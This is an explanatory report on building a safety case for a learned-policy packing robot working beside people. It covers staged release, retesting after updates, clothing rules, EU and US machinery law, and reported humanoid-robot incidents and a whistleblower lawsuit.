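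Context-aware software can control when the robot slows down, steps aside or kneels, and an independent stop takes over if anything still gets too close, whatever it is. For a handover, the site can allow contact in a small area at low speed, with force limits suited to a head. The robot would lose some efficiency, but protection wouldn't depend on whether a person resembles anyone in its training data.

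## Deciding whether the robot may work near people

Before someone signs the approval for the robot to run beside people, the site has to decide whether its evidence shows that the robot is safe enough. That evidence may include mannequin trials, conflict counts, simulator scores and a stopping-distance calculation. Engineers in fields such as rail and nuclear power make this kind of decision using a safety case, a written argument that a particular system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular place. It starts with a claim, breaks the claim into steps that must all hold, and gives the evidence for each step.

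This layout makes weak evidence easier to spot. For example, a supplier's promotional video has no obvious place in it. Koetsier (2026) points out in *Humanoid Robots Are Leaving Safety Cages. Proving Actual Safety Is Harder* that a polished demonstration shows a robot under ideal conditions and gives no information about the rare situations that determine whether the robot is safe.

### A safety case for a packing robot

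Suppose a warehouse wants a two-armed robot with a VLA policy to work across a table from one packer, both filling boxes in the middle. A clear screen hangs over the middle of the table, with a gap beneath it big enough for hands and low boxes but too small for a head. Panels close off the space under the table. Sensors on the robot's side stop the arms when anything solid enters that side.

The claim might be: "With policy version 12 and under the conditions below, the robot at table 4 will not seriously injure the packer or anyone else who comes near it." The claim includes the version and the table because the evidence applies only to that version at that table.

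| Condition of use | Limit | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | 0.25 m/s near the gap, 1 m/s elsewhere | Limits the force on a hand and sets the stopping distance |
| Load | 2 kg; no blades, glass or hot items | A dropped box can injure a hand, and force limits don't make a blade safe |
| People | One packer; nobody on the robot's side while it runs | In HABIT's test with two people, both collisions happened when the two moved at once |
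| Clothing | No scarves, lanyards or loose sleeves at the gap | They can catch in a gripper |
| Posture | Any posture on the packer's side; mechanics lock off the power before entering the robot's side | The screen and panels work for any posture |
| Instructions | Three fixed packing commands | A new command could change the task |

With the arm and hand assumed in the earlier collision example, a blow at 0.25 metres per second puts about 52 newtons on the hand, whether the gripper is empty or holds 2 kilograms. The load limit is there because the robot might drop a box. If a hand is trapped against a box, the force depends on how soon the arm stops pushing, so the team has to measure it.

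| Step in the argument | Evidence | Refuse release if |
|---|---|---|
| The robot can't seriously injure the packer even if the policy ignores them | Force readings from a padded hand, both struck and trapped, while the policy receives images of an empty table; attempts to push a dummy head through the gap | A reading exceeds the force limit, or the head fits |
| Anything that enters the robot's side stops the arms in time | Mannequins in every pose and outfit from the test plan, from each direction | The sensors miss one combination, or an arm is still moving when it reaches the mannequin |
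| The policy rarely touches the packer's hands | Conflict trials with at least 20 packers | The results can't rule out more than one touch an hour |
| The conditions hold in daily work | A week of observation, including the cleaning shift | People regularly break one of them |
| Nobody can change the robot unnoticed | A record of the weights, software and camera positions, checked at every start | The supplier can update the policy without the site's approval |

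At the pace of HABIT's box-packing recordings, ruling out more than one touch an hour takes about 660 conflicts without a touch, or three hours of crowded work. But no number of conflicts without a touch can make up for a force reading above the limit. A policy that yields badly gives the packer sore knuckles when the force limits work, and the packer will probably report it. If the limits fail, the packer's safety depends on a network that may not respond to the packer at all. The limits and numbers here are examples, and a real site would set its own.

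Someone who doesn't answer to the project manager should then look for flaws in the argument. For example, they might ask what happens if the packer lifts the screen to clear a jam. A switch that stops the arms when the screen moves would address this, but the switch needs its own test. They might also ask what happens if the heating fails and everyone works in a coat. The coat shouldn't affect the screen, but its sleeves may break the clothing rule.

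A supplier may also want to add software that identifies the packer. Samuel Reeves, chief executive of Fort Robotics, described software that gives a robot a person's location and pose so that the robot can make safety decisions, according to Mint. If the safety case depends on such software, the evidence should include its miss rate for each pose and outfit.

### From a fence to a shared table

Few sites will have all this evidence on the first day, so the robot can start behind a fence and earn its way out.

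| Stage | How the robot works | What allows the next stage | What forces a step back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fenced | Full speed behind a barrier whose gate stops it | Force, stopping and sensor tests pass; the policy passes its mannequin trials | A failed protective stop takes the robot out of service |
| Supervised | Trained packers share the table; a supervisor holds an emergency stop | 660 conflicts without a touch, counting every emergency stop as a touch; the conditions hold for a month | A force above the limit, or a pose or outfit that the sensors miss, sends it back behind the fence |
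| Shared space | No dedicated supervisor | | A touch that nobody can explain, or repeated breaches of the conditions, brings the supervisor back; a force above the limit or a missed person brings back the fence |

The fenced stage can also provide evidence about how the policy responds to people. If the barrier is transparent, the robot's cameras record workers in whatever they are wearing, and the team can later compare the policy's commands with and without workers in view. A robot that moves to shared space in July after six weeks of trials will not have recorded anyone in a winter coat, so the team should treat the first cold week as a new test.

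Supervision is temporary, and a supervisor who has watched a robot work without problems for three weeks will start looking at a phone. The safety case therefore shouldn't count the supervisor as protection. The supervisor's job is to record what happens and stop the robot when the recorded events look wrong.

Any worker should be able to move the robot down a stage immediately, without a meeting. Moving it up should require the signature of whoever approved the safety case. If moving down a stage costs the shift its production bonus, people will explain away incidents in which the robot touches someone.

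### Changes that require new tests

| Change | What it could affect | What to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| New model weights from the supplier | The policy's response to anyone | Mannequin and conflict trials, with the counts restarted |
| Fine-tuning on a new task | The policy may stop yielding | The same conflicts before and after |
| A moved camera | The policy's commands and its view of people | Matched images with and without a person, then mannequin and conflict trials |
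| A slower computer or a software update | Reaction time | Timing tests with the padded arm |
| A new gripper or product | Force, drops and stopping distance | Force, load and stopping tests |
| A new uniform | Both the policy and the sensors | Sensor tests, then conflict trials in the uniform |
| A day with costumes | Both the policy and the sensors | Sensor tests for each costume, or put the fence back for the day |

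Changing only the camera's position was enough to make Xing and colleagues' policy carry out the wrong instruction. A change of uniform is even easier to overlook than a moved camera, because nobody touches the robot. If the purchasing department orders a darker jacket, a laser scanner that has worked for two years gets less light back from the sleeves.

Frequent updates are much less disruptive when the protection is independent of the policy. The 64-combination test plan takes about 43 hours, so if a supplier sends new weights every month, the site needs a working week to test each update. At the packing table, the screen, force limits and sensors don't depend on the weights. The robot can therefore return to the supervised stage after an update while the team repeats the policy's tests, provided the update didn't change the safety controller. If the policy's yielding were the main protection,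 the robot would have to go back behind the fence after every update.

### Changing the clothes or changing the robot

A site could avoid some of this work by regulating what people wear. If everybody at the table wears the same grey overall, the team has only one outfit to test. Such a rule is cheap and can start immediately. A rule against scarves and loose sleeves is necessary however well the robot detects people.

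But the people who break a clothing rule are often those who have never heard of it, such as a courier, a firefighter or a colleague's child in a Halloween costume. Others can't follow it because they wear religious dress or their job requires a welding jacket or a cold-store coat. And no rule can control posture in an emergency, such as when someone faints.

A clothing rule can also make the robot less safe. The policy may learn to yield to the uniform instead of the person, and extra reflective strips may stop a detector from responding, as happened in Kidd and Spivey's experiment.

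A strict dress code may also be unfair, because a worker who forgets the overall and is injured gets blamed for the injury. Workplace safety practice generally puts changes to equipment ahead of rules for workers, partly because equipment changes don't depend on workers remembering them.

The case for a rule is strongest at a site that actually controls entry. In a cleanroom, everyone passes through a changing room and comes out in the same suit, so a test in that suit covers nearly everyone. Making a robot safe for whoever appears also reduces its output. The packing robot, for example, moves at a quarter of its full speed near the gap, so it will fill fewer boxes.

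A manager can judge each clothing rule by what might happen if someone breaks it. If a sleeve might get caught, the rule is sensible. If the robot might not stop for the person, the site is using a dress code in place of a sensor, and the manager should refuse to release the robot for work near people. By this test, a performer in a mascot suit may walk past the packing table but may not reach through the gap.

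### European law at the end of 2026

As of December 2026, robots sold in the European Union still fall under the Machinery Directive of 2006. The Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), replaces it on 20 January 2027. The directive governs machinery placed on the market up to 19 January, according to TÜV NORD's *Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, so the two do not overlap.

The new regulation is stricter about machine learning that protects people. The European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products* lists six categories that an independent body must assess. Two of them cover safety components and built-in systems that use machine learning for safety functions and have "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour".

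It isn't clear whether this includes a network that stopped learning before delivery, as most do. Cristal Standards (2025) notes that the regulation doesn't define the term. Industry associations also found it unclear and asked for at least two more years, according to IBF Solutions' *Joint industry statement on MR requirements*. The European Trade Union Confederation opposed a delay in November 2025, arguing that independent assessment is crucial for such machines. By March 2026, the associations had dropped the request on AI without giving a reason.

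The packing robot probably avoids the problem, because ordinary sensors, a screen and force limits protect people. If a supplier uses a learned person detector to trigger the stop, or counts the policy's yielding as a safety function, planning for an independent assessment would be prudent.

The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, was originally going to apply alongside machinery law. Under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, only a few articles of the AI Act now apply directly to high-risk AI in machinery. The European Commission must instead add equivalent requirements to the Machinery Regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. According to EUROGIP, a French body concerned with occupational risks, a manufacturer in principle won't need a separate assessment under the AI Act.

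| Date | What changes |
|---|---|
| 20 January 2027 | The Machinery Regulation replaces the directive |
| 2 December 2027 | The AI Act's high-risk duties begin for listed uses, such as AI that screens job applicants |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties begin for AI in regulated products; the equivalent requirements for machinery must apply by this date |

Whether a VLA policy is high-risk depends partly on the term "safety component". EU law now defines this as any component that is meant to protect people or whose failure or malfunction endangers them. According to an explanatory passage in the same law, AI intended solely for automation doesn't fulfil a safety function. A packing policy has no protective purpose, but a malfunction could swing an arm into somebody. A supplier will probably cite the explanatory passage, so a cautious buyer should also check the part of the definition that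 covers malfunctions. The AI Act also treats a safety component as high-risk only if the product needs independent assessment, which depends on the unsettled meaning of "self-evolving".

None of this delays the duty to assess risks. In May 2026, shortly before the EU adopted the change, the law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) advised manufacturers to use current technical standards until harmonised ones appear, and to take account of the state of science and technology. A manufacturer could find it hard to defend ignoring published evidence on unusual poses and clothing.

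The Machinery Regulation has exceptions for some places where people may wear costumes. It excludes equipment made specifically for fairgrounds or amusement parks, so a theme park's show robot may fall outside it, though a general-purpose packing robot in the park's warehouse wouldn't. At trade fairs, exhibitors may show a machine that doesn't comply if a sign makes this clear, but they must still protect people during demonstrations.

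### American law

In the United States, the Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970 requires employers to keep workplaces free of recognized hazards that cause, or are likely to cause, death or serious physical harm. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which enforces the act, has traditionally had no standard specifically for robots. It relies on this general duty and on its rules for guarding machines and locking off power during maintenance. Its guidance on robots describes hazards and ways to control them but doesn't create new legal duties.

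No US federal agency approves industrial robots before sale in the way that notified bodies assess some machinery in Europe, so the employer's own tests can matter a great deal. A manager who has read test results showing that the robot hits kneeling workers would struggle to argue later that nobody recognized the hazard. Some states, including California, run their own workplace-safety programmes, so the employer should check both federal and state rules before release.

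### Who answers for what

Three organisations usually share the work: the maker of the robot or policy, the integrator that builds the workstation, and the employer. How they divide it varies with contracts and national law.

| Organisation | Answers for | What the site should get in writing |
|---|---|---|
| Maker | The design of the robot and policy, and the instructions for using them | Which people were in the training data, what the operators did in conflicts, and notice of every update |
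| Integrator | The finished station, including the gripper, sensors, screen and stopping distance | The risk assessment and the measured forces and stopping times |
| Employer | Who comes near, what they wear, training, maintenance and the decision to run the robot | Its own signed safety case |

The European Union treats anyone who builds a machine and puts it into service for their own use as its manufacturer, so an employer can become one without intending to. For example, a warehouse that buys two arms, downloads an open VLA policy and assembles its own packing station takes on a manufacturer's duties. But a robot that lacks only the software for a use its maker foresaw already counts as machinery when it arrives.

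Modifying a robot can have the same effect. Nemko Digital, which advises companies on compliance, explains that whoever makes a substantial modification must carry out a full conformity assessment and attach a new CE marking, the maker's declaration that the product meets EU rules. Under the legal definition, a physical or digital change is substantial only if the manufacturer did not plan it, it creates a hazard or increases a risk, and it makes new protective measures necessary, such as guards that require changes to the safety controls.

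Fine-tuning that makes the policy yield less often may not meet this definition if the existing stop still protects everyone. A new uniform doesn't meet it, because it isn't a change to the machine. Some changes that call for retesting under the table therefore don't legally require a new conformity assessment, and a site that retests only when the law requires a new assessment will test too rarely.

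The Machinery Regulation covers how manufacturers design and build machines, and it lets EU member states set their own rules to protect the workers who use them. Separate workplace duties still apply to a robot with a CE marking, so the marking alone isn't enough to decide whether a mechanic may kneel beside it.

### Incidents and a lawsuit

In the best-known recent incident, a Unitree G1 humanoid in a blue clown wig kicked a boy in the stomach during a show at a tourist site in Xinjiang, China, according to NDTV's *Humanoid Robot In Clown Wig Roundhouse Kicks Child In China, Video Viral* (2026). A video shows the kick. Citing Shanghai Daily, NDTV reports that the boy was not seriously hurt and that his mother criticised the staff for reacting slowly.

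It is less certain what controlled the robot. According to RT en Español's *Robot humanoide golpea a un niño con una brutal patada voladora* (2026), the parents alleged that staff were operating it and that it was not autonomous. Lim (2026), in *The Moment a Child Approached, a Kick to the Stomach*, describes a kindergarten boy who leaned in during the robot's spinning kick, and notes that shows with programmed moves have become popular in China. No investigator appears to have published a finding on the cause.

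None of these reports mentions a VLA policy or attributes the kick to the child's clothing, size or posture. If the kick was a programmed move or a remote command, it would have hit anyone who stood there. The obvious missing protection was a barrier beyond the reach of the robot's leg, which would have worked whatever was controlling the robot.

Similar shows have gone wrong before. Lim reports that a G1 injured a child in Shanxi in March when it swung an arm during a dance. NDTV describes a robot at a school sports day in May that fell and then kicked toward the performers around it. NDTV says the robot fell because the number of people present confused it, but gives no technical evidence.

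Humanoid makers told the Wall Street Journal that they knew of no one seriously hurt or killed by such a robot, according to Mint. This is mildly reassuring, but the makers may not have heard of every case, and many of the robots have worked behind barriers. In the same report, Brad Porter, whose company Cobot makes wheeled robots, asked for some perspective. His machines move at walking speed and don't have a crushing grip. That is a good argument for weaker robots, but it doesn't apply to a 129-kilogram humanoid.

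A lawsuit against Figure AI concerns how the company treats its safety evidence. Robert Gruendel, its former head of product safety, filed the suit in a federal court in California on 21 November 2025. Bloomberg Law's *Figure AI Worker Sues Over Firing After Raising Safety Risks* (2025) reports his claim that the company fired him days after he raised safety concerns with executives.

Thubron reports further allegations by Gruendel in *AI robots with the power to crush skulls?*. Gruendel claims he warned executives that the robots could fracture a human skull, and that one had cut a quarter-inch gash in a steel refrigerator door during a malfunction. He also claims that the company "gutted" a safety plan after he had presented it to two prospective investors. Figure AI denies the allegations and says it dismissed him for poor performance. No court appears to have ruled on the claims.

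It isn't clear from the reported allegations in the lawsuit whether Figure AI's VLA model, Helix, was controlling the robot when it damaged the refrigerator, and the allegations don't involve an unfamiliar person. The lawsuit is therefore not evidence of how often VLA robots hurt people. It does suggest an easy precaution. Whoever signs the safety case should get the raw test results, including the failures, directly from the engineers who ran the tests, and should ask them in private whether they would sign it.
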